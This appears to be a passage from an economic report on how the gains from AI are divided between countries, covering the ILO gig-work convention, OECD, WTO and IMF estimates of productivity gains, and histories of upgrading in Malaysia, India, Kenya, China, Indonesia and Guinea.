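On 12 June 2026 the ILO's member states adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The convention covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm, and the correct classification of workers as employees or self-employed. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), it applies to all platform workers whatever their legal status. WageIndicator's *A Historic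 Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* lists online data annotation among the jobs covered.

The ILO's platform labour convention binds only the countries that ratify it. It should help someone like the Venezuelans Posada studied, who were paid by the task, more than someone like Grace, who had an employment contract with a company that runs offices. That company is probably not a digital labour platform in the treaty's sense. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, a report on the draft treaty by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, traces data workers' problems both to their status as contractors and to the nature of the work.

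Tubaro and colleagues argue that reclassifying platform workers as employees would not be enough, because Malagasy office staff with contracts also don't share in the client's wealth. They suggest wider use of laws like France's, which makes large companies responsible for labour and human rights throughout their supply chains. Because such a law applies to the buyer, it would still apply if the buyer moved the work from Nairobi to Cairo.

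## Economic models of the gains from using AI

A country can earn almost nothing from supplying data or labour to AI companies and still gain a great deal from using their models. An accountant in Nairobi who uses AI to finish tax returns in half the time may add more to Kenya's income than several data annotators do. No statistical office measures such gains directly, so economists estimate them. Some extrapolate from experiments on single tasks, while others start from data on how people already use chatbots. Their totals differ enormously, but rich countries gain the most so far under both methods.

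### From one task to national income

Many of the models start from a formula by the economist Daron Acemoglu. For each industry, it multiplies the share of tasks that AI can help with (the industry's exposure), the productivity gain on those tasks, and the rise in the share of firms that use AI.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, applies this formula to 45 industries in 76 countries. It sets the gain per task at 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experiments. Results ranged from 14 per cent in customer service to 56 per cent in coding. About half of all tasks in finance and software are exposed to AI, but only 10 to 20 per cent in construction.

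Adoption is the hardest part to predict. In 2024 only about 4 per cent of firms in the average OECD country used AI intensively in their main work. The central scenario assumes that AI will spread as quickly as computers and the internet, which about 40 per cent of American firms used ten years after they became easy to use. The slow scenario assumes that AI will spread at the pace of electricity, and the fast scenario at the pace of mobile phones.

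The table applies the formula to two invented countries, a large one that adopts AI quickly and a small one that adopts it slowly. Knowledge-intensive services are industries such as finance, software and consulting.

| Step | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on each exposed task | 30% | 30% |
| Exposed tasks in knowledge-intensive services | 50% | 50% |
| Exposed tasks in the rest of the economy | 15% | 15% |
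| Rise in the share of firms using AI | 40 points | 5 points |
| Productivity gain in knowledge-intensive services | 6% | 0.75% |
| Productivity gain in the rest of the economy | 1.8% | 0.225% |
| Share of knowledge-intensive services in the economy | 40% | 20% |
| National productivity gain | 3.48% | 0.33% |

The large country gains ten times as much as the small one, mainly because its firms adopt AI faster. If the small country's firms adopted AI as quickly, its gain would be 2.64 per cent, even though it has fewer banks and software companies.

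Trade changes the small country's result. If it spends 10 per cent of its income on services from the large country, and competition there passes the 6 per cent productivity gain on to customers, the small country saves 0.6 per cent of its income. If it also earns 5 per cent of its income from exporting similar services, and its exporters have to match the lower price, they lose 0.3 per cent of national income. The small country's total gain is then 0.33 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.63 per cent.

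Filippucci and colleagues do this for all countries at once. They start from tables of what each industry bought from every other industry in the world in 2019, and add estimates of how readily buyers switch suppliers when prices change. Then they raise productivity in small steps and recalculate prices, wages and sales after each one. Workers can move between industries in their model, but machines and buildings can't. They multiply the result by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity usually brings. In the example, the large country gains 5.2 per cent and the small one 0.95 per cent over ten years, or about 0.5 and 0.09 percentage points a year.

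### Cheaper imports and lost sales

In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person in OECD countries. Over ten years this comes to about 1 per cent at the bottom of the range and 10 per cent at the top. Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia near the bottom. The annual gain is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and 0.2 to 1.2 points with fast adoption.

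Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain from AI in some Central and Eastern European countries, and for more than half in some Latin American ones. Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica lose part of this benefit because foreign competitors that adopt AI faster undercut their firms.

Filippucci and colleagues tested whether a country could simply wait for AI to make its imports cheaper. They reran the model for each country in turn, assuming that every country except that one adopted AI. The median OECD country gained only 0.03 points a year, because lost sales at home and abroad cancelled almost all the savings on imports. Britain, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports software, lost about 0.2 points a year because they became less competitive. Oil and mineral exporters such as Norway and Australia also lost heavily, because their customers can easily switch suppliers.

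A country might also learn to use AI from the firms that supply it. If this happens about as readily as it does with patented inventions, the effect is small. If the learning is about six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rise by 40 to 90 per cent. This stronger case is an illustration, since Filippucci and colleagues chose its strength to make the four countries catch up with the slowest European adopters.

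The results for developing countries depend heavily on adoption figures that nobody has measured consistently. Where official data were missing, Filippucci and colleagues predicted adoption from a country's digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation. This method put current adoption in India at 0.04 per cent of firms, although several surveys had found more use of AI in India and China than in the United States. They therefore mostly discuss a version that assumes 9.3 per cent adoption in both India and China, which then gain 0.4 to 1 point a year across the scenarios. The Latin American figures come from the same method without a similar correction. If the method also underestimates adoption in Mexico, Mexico's predicted gain is too low.

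The central scenario may be too cautious for rich countries as well. Its exposure figures describe what language models could do in 2023, with some allowance for software built on top of them, and models have improved greatly since. Business adoption in the European Union and the United States grew by about 50 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which is closer to the pace of mobile phones than of computers.

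### Catching up in use or in production

The World Trade Organization's model has a separate industry that trains and runs AI models and sells AI services to firms in other industries and countries. The WTO also assumes that AI makes trade cheaper, for example through translation and faster customs paperwork. The table shows how much higher GDP would be in 2040 with AI than without it, under four assumptions about poorer countries.

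| Assumption | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay behind in infrastructure and technology | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% |
| They close half the gap in digital infrastructure and policy | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| They also become more productive at using AI | 15.3% | about 14% | 12.4% |
| They catch up in producing AI services | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

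Low-income countries gain least if they stay behind and most if they catch up in using AI. Catching up in producing it adds almost nothing, since the last row is nearly the same as the second. According to the WTO, this is because countries can import AI services, and because these services make up only about 2 per cent of total output even in 2040, so a better AI industry matters much less than better use of AI in all the others.

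The four scenarios are assumptions, not forecasts, and the WTO doesn't say which is most likely. The first also differs from the rest in assuming that highly skilled workers benefit most, while the second and third favour workers with medium skills. Part of the difference between the first two rows may therefore come from this assumption rather than from internet connections or digital policy.

Even in the WTO's worst case, poor countries gain much more than the OECD model would predict. Their gain of 7.6 per cent over 15 years is about 0.5 percentage points a year, five times the bottom of the OECD's central range, which covers only much richer countries. One reason is that the WTO model includes cheaper trade, which the OECD model leaves out. Another is that the WTO takes its average productivity gain from earlier research and varies it by country, whereas the OECD model gives almost no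 gain to countries that barely adopt AI.

The WTO also finds that the return on capital rises about 14 per cent more than wages do. According to *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the scenarios, the size of this shift depends on how fast AI grows in the long run and how well workers and machines complement each other. All groups of workers still gain in real terms.

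### Obstacles in poorer countries

The WTO's third scenario requires firms in poor countries to use AI nearly as well as firms elsewhere. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), a mainly qualitative study for the OECD, examines the obstacles. Only 47 per cent of people in low-income countries have electricity, and 17 per cent of the rural population has coverage by mobile internet fast enough for chatbots (at least 4G). Almost all chatbot users worldwide have had some formal schooling, but 59 per cent of people in low-income countries have had none.

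Cost is another obstacle. The standard $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription costs about a quarter of average income in low-income countries, more than twice the share in India or Kenya. Even the $8 plan would cost about a tenth of average income in low-income countries.

Their workers are younger, and younger people take up AI faster, but Chaar and colleagues calculate that this would raise adoption by only 5 to 10 per cent, for example from 10 per cent of workers to 11. Some tools also work around poor infrastructure. A Colombian app that identifies banana diseases keeps most of its functions offline.

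Low-income economies rely heavily on agriculture and simple services, which have few tasks that a language model can speed up. Chaar and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise productivity in low-income countries by roughly half as much as in advanced ones. The estimate may be optimistic, since ChatGPT use per person is about ten times lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones.

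### Counting the hours that AI saves

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, estimates the gains from what people already do with AI. It uses a sample of about a million conversations with the chatbot Claude, which its developer, Anthropic, publishes regularly. The company sorts the conversations by occupational task and country, and estimates how long each task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen multiply the hours saved by local wages and scale the result up to all AI chatbots.

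For example, about 4.3 per cent of the conversations in the February 2026 sample were about modifying existing software. If people had 800 million conversations a week with all chatbots, 34 million would be of this kind. At an estimated 3.24 hours saved per conversation, they would save 111 million hours a week. At an American programmer's wage of $50.89 an hour, that time would be worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

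At each country's own wages, the time saved across all tasks in 86 countries is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of their combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96 per cent of this total. The other 4 per cent, about $108 billion, is spread across all the middle-income and low-income countries in the sample, which excludes China because Anthropic doesn't operate there. The time saved is worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income countries.

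The $2.7 trillion estimate depends on several guesses about the number of conversations. Fan and Nguyen assume that half of Claude's monthly users are active on any day, that each active user has three conversations a day, and that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use. Other plausible assumptions give totals between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion. The time savings are Claude's estimates, not measurements.

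In poorer countries, the savings go mostly to a small group of professionals. Fan and Nguyen use an index that is 0 if the savings are spread across occupations in proportion to employment and approaches 1 if they all go to the best-paid jobs. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5 per cent of workers. Concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, which suggests that AI is reaching more kinds of work in those countries.

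For countries with few users, the index probably exaggerates concentration. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides any task with only a few conversations in a country. If Tanzanian programmers use Claude often enough to pass the limit but teachers and shopkeepers don't, only the programmers appear in the data. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow over time, all visible conversations belonged to the same occupational group.

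### Why time saved is not output

Suppose the accountant in Nairobi normally prepares eight tax returns a day, and AI cuts the time for each from 60 minutes to 45. Fan and Nguyen's method would count two hours saved. If she has enough clients, she can prepare between ten and eleven a day, and output rises by a third. If she has only eight, she goes home early, which is good for her but adds nothing to GDP. If her returns have to wait for a partner's signature, the firm may finish no more of them than before.

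Some of the hours counted as saved may be for work that no one would otherwise have done. Helping students with coursework, for example, is counted as saving 2.52 hours per conversation, valued at the pay of people who work in education. But many students who ask a chatbot for help would not otherwise have hired a tutor, so in those cases nobody worked 2.52 hours less. These students may still learn something, but a tutor's wage is a poor measure of what that learning is worth.

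Fan and Nguyen warn that saved time doesn't automatically become output. They also cite a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most of which reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity or employment so far. A gain of 4.2 per cent of GDP would be almost half of what the best-placed countries gain over ten years in the OECD's central scenario. Rich countries are unlikely to have added that much to their output by February 2026.

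The OECD model has a milder version of this problem. It treats time saved on a task as higher productivity and assumes that the share of people in work stays the same. If firms can't find a use for the freed time, the model's results are also too high.

### How much of the gain users keep

If the time saved is worth even a fraction of $2.7 trillion, users gain much more than the labs earn. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is 4 per cent of $2.7 trillion. The table shows how this share changes if people put only part of the saved time to use.

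| Share of saved time that becomes useful | Value ($ billion a year) | Left for users after paying the two labs ($ billion) | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,700 | 2,592 | 4% |
| 25% | 675 | 567 | 16% |
| 10% | 270 | 162 | 40% |
| 4% | 108 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is unlikely, because customers probably wouldn't pay $108 billion for something worth no more than that. Some firms, however, are surely still paying for experiments that will fail.

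The comparison is rough. The revenue figure is from later in the year than the time savings, and it includes sales to software developers through the labs' programming interfaces, while Fan and Nguyen's total excludes use through those interfaces. Both differences overstate the labs' share, while leaving out the revenue of Google, Microsoft and others understates it.

Anthropic's revenue can be compared more directly with the value of the time its own users save. Fan and Nguyen put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in early 2026, of which $3.5 billion came from sources other than the programming interface (API). That $3.5 billion was about half a per cent of the $675 billion of saved time that their assumptions imply for Claude's users. For the API, they made a separate rough estimate of $1.14 trillion in saved time, against $10.5 billion in revenue, or 0.9 per cent. By the third quarter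 of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion, almost five times as much, so its share of the gains may have risen unless use grew equally fast.

### What the models leave out

The OECD model excludes the production of AI. It doesn't account for what firms pay for access to AI models, who owns the companies that sell them, or any power those companies have to charge more than their costs. Filippucci and colleagues justify this by assuming that competition between AI producers keeps prices low for the next ten years.

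The small country in the earlier example shows how much these omissions could matter. If its national income is $100 billion a year, its gain of 0.95 per cent is $945 million a year by the end of the decade. Each of the other rows shows how one change affects that result.

| Change to the model | Small country's gain ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 945 |
| 200,000 workers each need a foreign subscription at $20 a month | 897 |
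| The subscription costs $60 a month | 801 |
| Foreign service firms pass on only half of their cost savings | 720 |

Payments to labs reduce the gain only slightly at current prices, though market power could increase their effect. The largest loss comes from market power among the banks, consultancies and software firms that use AI. If they keep half of their savings as profit, the prices of the small country's imports fall by only half as much. Its own exporters also face less pressure, which offsets part of the loss. The WTO cites research finding that firms in digital-intensive industries already have mark-ups 2 to 3 percentage points higher than other firms.

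Counting profits would shift the estimated gains towards the countries where AI companies and their shareholders are. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia's operating profit is about $310 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of American GDP, which is as large as a year's gain from using AI at the top of the OECD's central range. Adding such profits would raise the estimate for the United States, slightly raise those for countries with large holdings of American shares, and barely change those for Mexico or Kenya.

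The WTO's model counts payments for AI, because firms in it buy AI services, often from abroad. But the model's three channels (cheaper trade, the replacement of labour by AI services, and higher productivity) don't include market power, which the WTO discusses separately. The WTO also reports GDP instead of national income. With returns to capital rising faster than wages, a country whose data centres and banks are foreign-owned would see its national income rise less than its GDP.

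The OECD study also leaves out the possibility that companies in rich countries use AI to replace customer service and other offshore work, which would lower the estimates for the countries that do this work. However, the WTO cites research in which firms that adopted AI were more likely to move work abroad, so it isn't certain whether AI would reduce or increase offshoring.

### Large gains for users and concentrated profits

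Company accounts show profits going to a few firms in a few countries, while the models show most of the benefit coming from use. Both can be true because the accounts show how customers' payments are divided, while the models estimate what customers gain, most of it beyond the price they pay. In the earlier example, a Kenyan software company paid an American lab $100, of which about $90 stayed in the United States and $1 went to all the countries that supply data work combined. Suppose the company's staff save time worth $1,000 and use a quarter of it to do extra work worth $250. After paying the $100, Kenya gains $150, although almost none of the payment comes back to it.

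Suppose AI services reach 2 per cent of world output, as the WTO projects, and a third of those sales is rent. The rent would then equal 0.7 per cent of world output. If all of it went to one country that produces a quarter of world output, that country would gain a large sum, equal to 2.7 per cent of its own output. For a low-income country, the difference between the WTO's worst and best scenarios is 7.7 per cent of GDP, far more than it could hope to earn from a small share of the AI industry.

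Rich countries receive most of the profits and, by Fan and Nguyen's count, 96 per cent of the value of the time saved, so the importance of use doesn't make the division between countries more equal. The users' share depends on competition. In the farming application example, Brazilian users gained $5,000 when both the labs and the application firms had rivals, and $312.50 when neither did. If the leading labs faced fewer rivals, or open-weight models fell too far behind to be an alternative, part of the users' gain in these economic models would become profit in the United States or China.

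## Country histories of moving up the chain

Most countries may gain more from using AI than from supplying it, but their governments also want better-paid work in the chain. Several have pursued it for decades, in chips, office services or minerals. To make their histories easier to compare, each one covers where the country entered, what it moved into, who owned the firms, what the state did, and how much of the gain stayed in the country. The table sorts six cases by Humphrey and Schmitz's four kinds of upgrading: process (doing the same work more efficiently), product (more demanding work), functional (a new role, such as design) and chain (existing skills used in a new industry).

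| Country | Way in | Upgrading so far | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Chip assembly for export, from 1971 | Process and product in most plants; functional in some foreign plants and a few local design firms | Foreign chipmakers |
| India | Software and office services for foreign clients | All four, though its own AI models are a small part | Indian companies, plus foreign firms' Indian offices |
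| Kenya | Labelling and content moderation for foreign clients | Product, partly reversed when clients left | Foreign outsourcing firms |
| China's poorer regions | Labelling for Chinese technology firms | Process and product; the functional upgrading is in richer cities | Chinese companies |
| Indonesia | Ore exports | Functional (mining to refining), large in nickel and small in bauxite | Mostly Chinese refiners |
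| Guinea | Ore exports | Almost none | Mostly foreign mining companies |

### Malaysia: from assembling chips to designing them

From 1958 Malaysia tried to replace imports by giving incentives to factories that supplied the home market, but that market was small and the factories had stopped growing by 1965. In the early 1970s the government turned to exports and opened free trade zones, where foreign companies got tax holidays, tariff-free imports and quick approvals. It had restricted trade unions in 1967. Rasiah (2015), in *The industrial policy experience of the electronics industry in Malaysia*, credits the zones' simple approvals and security for Malaysia's advantage over the Philippines, which had many more English speakers willing to work for low wages. By the mid-1970s Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Hitachi were all assembling chips in Malaysia. Unemployment fell from 8.1 per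 cent in 1971 to 4 per cent in 1980.

For the first twenty years Malaysia's government wanted jobs and exports from foreign electronics companies and didn't press them to do harder work. Competition between chipmakers still brought process upgrading, as the plants automated and tightened quality control. Moving into new roles, such as wafer fabrication (making circuits on discs of silicon) and chip design, depended on government money. In the late 1980s Hewlett-Packard took some of its wafer fabrication to Singapore because Malaysia wouldn't pay a grant in advance. Malaysia began giving research grants to foreign electronics firms in 2005 and let them bring in foreign researchers. Infineon, Osram and ON Semiconductor then opened wafer plants, and Intel and AMD moved some chip design there.

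In 2014 Malaysia had 39 semiconductor companies, six of them Malaysian. Rasiah surveyed 21 of the foreign companies and four of the Malaysian ones. Twenty of the foreign companies did at least some research and development, and seven had mature research operations. Only one of the Malaysian companies did any, and none had a mature operation. Malaysia therefore moved into higher-value work, but mostly inside companies whose profits belong to foreigners.

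The government also tried to create a Malaysian chip manufacturer. It planned Silterra in 1995 and opened the plant in 2000, but the company never came close to the leading manufacturers. The German group X-Fab took over its sister company, 1st Silicon. Rasiah blames the choice of managers, who had not worked at leading firms. Taiwan, by contrast, had hired Morris Chang, a veteran of the American industry, to build TSMC.

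SkyeChip is the best example of a Malaysian-owned company in a well-paid role. It began in Penang in 2019 and has no factory. It licenses ready-made circuit designs, such as the part of a chip that exchanges data with high-bandwidth memory, and designs whole chips to order. The Star's *SkyeChip listing set to spur industry* (2026) reports that the company has more than 318 designers and more than 100 patent filings. In August 2025 it launched the MARS1000, a 7-nanometre processor for "edge" AI, which runs inside a device such as a camera or robot rather than in a data centre. The Star's *Malaysia launches first local edge AI processor, MARS1000* (2025) reports that it was the first edge AI processor designed in Malaysia.

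SkyeChip made a profit of RM48 million on revenue of RM155 million, or about $38 million, in the year to March 2026 (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). That is 31 per cent of sales, a margin one would expect from design rather than assembly. The company listed on the Malaysian stock exchange in May 2026. Its founders kept their shares, and Malaysian pension and state funds were among the main buyers of the new shares, which made up 22.3 per cent of the company, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SkyeChip Berhad inks underwriting agreement*. Most of the profit therefore probably stays with Malaysians.

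SkyeChip's income comes from licences and custom design, not from the MARS1000. Over 90 per cent of it comes from customers in China and Taiwan, and the five largest clients supply 72 per cent. In October 2026 the government presented the MARS1000 again, with five other local designs. AsiaOne's *Malaysia unveils homegrown chips worth RM300m* (2026) reports that the economy minister said the chips still had to win customers and meet the industry's qualification requirements. Tech Wire Asia suggests that Malaysian designs appeal to Chinese chipmakers that want to avoid American restrictions on technology. The United States could close off this market, though SkyeChip expects no material effect from one recent round of rules, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*.

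Malaysian designers also depend on foreign factories, because plants in Malaysia make only older types of chip. Some have joined the network around Rapidus, a Japanese company that wants to make 2-nanometre chips (Tan, 2026, *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*).

The state's part in SkyeChip's rise is hard to measure. Until September 2025 a tax concession cut the company's effective tax rate from 24 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, which would be worth about RM10 million a year on its latest profit. The government has also backed a RM1.1 billion agreement that gives local designers access to the technology of the British company Arm and should train 10,000 engineers. SkyeChip was already profitable when it received its offer under that agreement, just before it listed, so the agreement can't explain its success so far.

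### How much Malaysia keeps

Foreign companies accounted for 96 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in electrical and electronic manufacturing in 2023 and 2024, according to figures in *Malaysia's E&E Industry* (2026), a brochure from MIDA, the government's investment agency. SkyeChip's revenue equals 0.03 per cent of the RM601 billion of goods that the sector exported in 2024.

Foreign-owned companies in all industries added RM318.5 billion of value in Malaysia in 2023 and paid RM57.9 billion of it, or 18 per cent, to their workers, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025). The other 82 per cent covered profits, taxes and the replacement of equipment. The total includes oil and gas, which employ few people for the value they produce, so the workers' share in electronics is probably higher.

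Malaysia supplies about 6 per cent of the world's chip exports, the sixth-largest share, but it is a net importer of nearly all the materials, components and equipment that go into them. These figures come from *NIMP 2030 and Semiconductors* (2024) by AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast and East Asia. Manufacturing fell from about 31 per cent of Malaysian GDP in 2000 to 21 per cent in 2019, at a much lower income level than rich countries had when they went through the same decline. Lee finds in *Global Value Chains and Premature Deindustrialisation in Malaysia* (2022) that the country's position in value chains improved while manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy.

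Cheap foreign labour is part of the reason Malaysian factories have not upgraded more. Rasiah says that immigrant workers helped factories survive competition from China, the Philippines and Indonesia, but also kept wages low and reduced the pressure to upgrade. The Malaysian trade ministry's *Electrical & Electronics* acknowledges that some segments still rely heavily on these workers.

### India: software firms first, models later

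Indian companies began selling programmers' time to foreign clients in the 1970s. The industry grew quickly after 1991, when the government set up software parks with good data connections and tax relief for exporters. In the year to March 2025 the technology sector had revenue of about $283 billion and employed 5.8 million people, according to Nasscom, its trade association. The largest exporters, such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, are Indian companies, unlike the owners of Malaysia's chip plants, so India received much of the profit as well as the wages. Foreign companies also run about 1,700 offices in India, which have taken on more design and research over time.

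Annotation pays much worse than the software work India already had. Nasscom estimated that 70,000 Indians worked in annotation in 2020 and brought in $250 million, or about $3,600 each. Revenue per worker in the whole technology sector was about $49,000 in 2025. The difference in years and the many part-time annotators can't explain most of this fourteenfold gap. Annotation would be a step down for a programmer in Bengaluru, but it may be the first office job available to someone in a small town.

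A few Indian organisations have improved the terms for data workers. Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, pays people about $5 an hour to record and check speech in Indian languages, and pays them again if it resells the data. Annotators elsewhere almost never have a claim on later sales. This is product upgrading, and it depends on buyers who want languages that few other suppliers can offer.

India achieved functional upgrading through firms that wrote their own software. Zoho, based in Chennai, sells business applications worldwide and still belongs to its founders. Freshworks also started in Chennai, but it moved its headquarters to California and listed on Nasdaq in 2021, so a company built on Indian product design became partly American. The World Bank finds that India is among the leading middle-income countries in the share of job advertisements that call for AI skills.

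The Indian government also wants models built in India. In 2024 it approved a programme of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), which rents out chips to Indian developers below the market price. The government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. These models must compete with Chinese open-weight models that are free to download, so they are more likely to earn money from Indian-language uses and government services than from exports.

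The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) predicts that India will gain mainly by adopting AI quickly. The country has skilled workers, plentiful data, and public systems for digital identity and payments that companies can build on. The main obstacles are a shortage of data centres and an electricity network that needs heavy investment.

### Kenya: clients that can leave

Kenya's government named outsourcing as a priority industry in its 2008 development plan, and undersea cables made fast internet connections affordable from 2009. Samasource, a San Francisco non-profit that later became the company Sama, hired people in Nairobi to do simple digital tasks. Its workers later labelled video for self-driving cars, moderated Facebook posts and sorted violent texts for OpenAI's filter. The work became more demanding, but clients still wrote the instructions and often supplied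 the software, so Sama never took over designing data sets or products.

Clients left repeatedly. Sama and OpenAI ended their contracts in early 2022, months ahead of schedule. Sama gave up content moderation in January 2023, cutting about 260 jobs, after a former moderator sued it and Meta over working conditions. Remotasks cut off its Kenyan workers in 2024, and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta withdrew in April 2026. At about 30,000 shillings a month, 1,000 jobs pay about $2.8 million a year in wages, which is less than Kenya earns from tea exports in a day. The loss was serious for the workers but small for the country, because annotation had never brought in much.

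After the lawsuits, journalists traced moderation for Meta to a contractor in Ghana. This doesn't prove that Meta left Kenya because of the courts, since contracts also end for ordinary reasons. But Kenya's bargaining position was weak. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* finds data-work outsourcing companies in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mainly serving as offshore centres for North American and European clients. These companies often hire graduates from unrelated fields, so their clients don't depend on skills found only in Kenya.

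Kenya may have better prospects in other services. Information technology, finance and professional services supplied only 2 per cent of its jobs but 19 per cent of its growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Some of these firms can sell to Kenyan customers, who are less likely than foreign ones to leave at short notice.

### China's annotation centres

China also moved annotation to low-wage areas, but within its own borders. Baidu opened a large centre in Taiyuan, in the coal province of Shanxi, in 2018. In 2019 Alibaba's charitable foundation began training women in rural Guizhou to label data as an anti-poverty project. Local governments offered cheap offices, subsidies and recruits from vocational schools. In 2024 the National Data Administration chose seven cities as official annotation bases, including Datong in Shanxi and Baoding in Hebei. In 2025 it counted 58,000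 annotation workers in those cities and more than 8.3 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) of related output. The government wants the industry to grow by over 20 per cent a year until 2027.

The jobs have some of the same problems as those in Nairobi. Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational students were labelling data as compulsory "internships", sometimes for less than the local minimum wage. The official figures don't cover pay or how many workers move to better jobs, and officials who run a development programme have reason to report good numbers.

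The crucial difference from Kenya is that the clients are Chinese companies. Baidu and Alibaba can move work from Shanxi to Guizhou, but the Chinese government can influence them in a way that Kenya can't influence Meta. Datong gets wages, as Kenya does, while the profit from the finished model goes to Beijing and Hangzhou and so stays in China. To copy this policy, Kenya would need its own AI companies to buy the labels.

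### Indonesia and Guinea: ore without refining

Indonesia tried to move from mining into refining by banning exports of unprocessed bauxite in January 2014. Its bauxite production fell from more than 55 million tonnes in 2013 to under 3 million in 2014. The Chinese refineries that had bought the ore looked for another source, and a consortium that included a Chinese aluminium company opened mines in Guinea in 2015. Guinea's output grew from less than 20 million tonnes in 2014 to about 130 million in 2024. Indonesia relaxed the ban in 2017, after its main customers had found a new supplier.

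Indonesia banned bauxite exports again in June 2023. Some refineries have opened, but Chinese companies own the largest ones. An Indonesian state-owned refinery opened at Mempawah in Borneo in 2024, with a capacity of a million tonnes of alumina a year.

The ban on exports of nickel ore, in force since 2020, had a much larger effect. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, so Chinese steel and battery makers couldn't replace it as they had replaced the bauxite. They built smelters in Indonesia instead, and the country's exports of nickel products rose from around $3 billion in 2017 to over $30 billion in 2022. But Chinese companies control about three quarters of the refining capacity, and many received long tax holidays. Indonesia keeps wages, payments for ore and some tax, so the $30 billion overstates its gain, just as Mexico's server exports do. The coal plants that power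 the smelters also pollute the surrounding areas.

Guinea, which gained from Indonesia's first ban, now has the same ambition. Its only alumina refinery dates from 1960 and belongs to the Russian company Rusal. In 2022 the military government told mining companies to plan refineries. In 2024 it stopped exports by a subsidiary of Emirates Global Aluminium, and in 2025 it withdrew the company's licence for not building a refinery and gave the mine to a new state firm. A Chinese state company has since started work on a refinery. Guinea's ore goes to China largely because refining uses a lot of energy, which Guinea lacks.

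Gallium adds little to Guinea's bargaining power, although chipmakers need it. Bauxite typically contains about 50 grams of gallium a tonne, so the ore Guinea mines in a year holds around 6,500 tonnes, seven times the world's gallium production in 2025. A refinery that extracted gallium would give Guinea a second source of income, but producing much of it would push down the price.

### Is AI removing a step?

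India started with office services, and Kenya, Egypt and the Philippines have followed the same route. AI now does part of that work. The World Bank studied job advertisements from about 196,000 firms in South Asia and found that, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, postings for jobs at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI fell by 1.6 per cent relative to those at the 25th percentile. The drop was larger among globally connected firms than among local ones, which fits the idea that multinationals can easily move or automate tasks. Monthly listings for the white-collar occupations that AI can most readily replace fell by about 20 per cent.

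Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to employment. A company may stop advertising but keep its staff, and technology firms everywhere cut hiring after the pandemic boom. A separate study of postings in 84 economies found strong displacement in high-income countries but a small, statistically insignificant effect in poorer ones. The World Bank attributes the difference to slower adoption in poorer countries, so job losses may still come there. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would be vulnerable because they have built up service exports and many of their graduates are unemployed.

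Revelio Labs, an American workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of the workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

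Philippine contact centres and business-process firms say their industry is still growing. They added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That is roughly 3 per cent of the 1.8 million or so people employed in the country's somewhat broader outsourcing sector. The sector added about twice as many workers in 2024.

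Both reports can be right. If American and European companies close call centres at home and send the remaining calls to Manila, call-centre employment can fall worldwide while growing in the Philippines. An industry association also has reason to sound confident, and Revelio infers employment largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers in poorer countries don't have. Research on offshoring is mixed. The World Bank cites some studies in which AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries, some that found no effect, and some in which it displaced freelancers on online platforms.

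Young customer service workers in Manila learned to handle complaints by answering easy questions first, and chatbots now answer many of those. A country with a large, experienced industry could therefore keep expanding it for some years while a newcomer finds no simple work to start with.

### What a handful of histories can show

Studies of upgrading tend to cover countries that succeeded. Suppose 50 countries opened free trade zones in the 1970s and five of them now design chips. A researcher who studies only those five will find a free trade zone in each and may conclude that zones lead to chip design, although the other 45 countries also opened zones and do not design chips. Accounts of Kenya may instead overstate failure, because Nairobi has many English-speaking journalists and campaigners, and a client that leaves after a scandal gets more attention than one that renews its contract.

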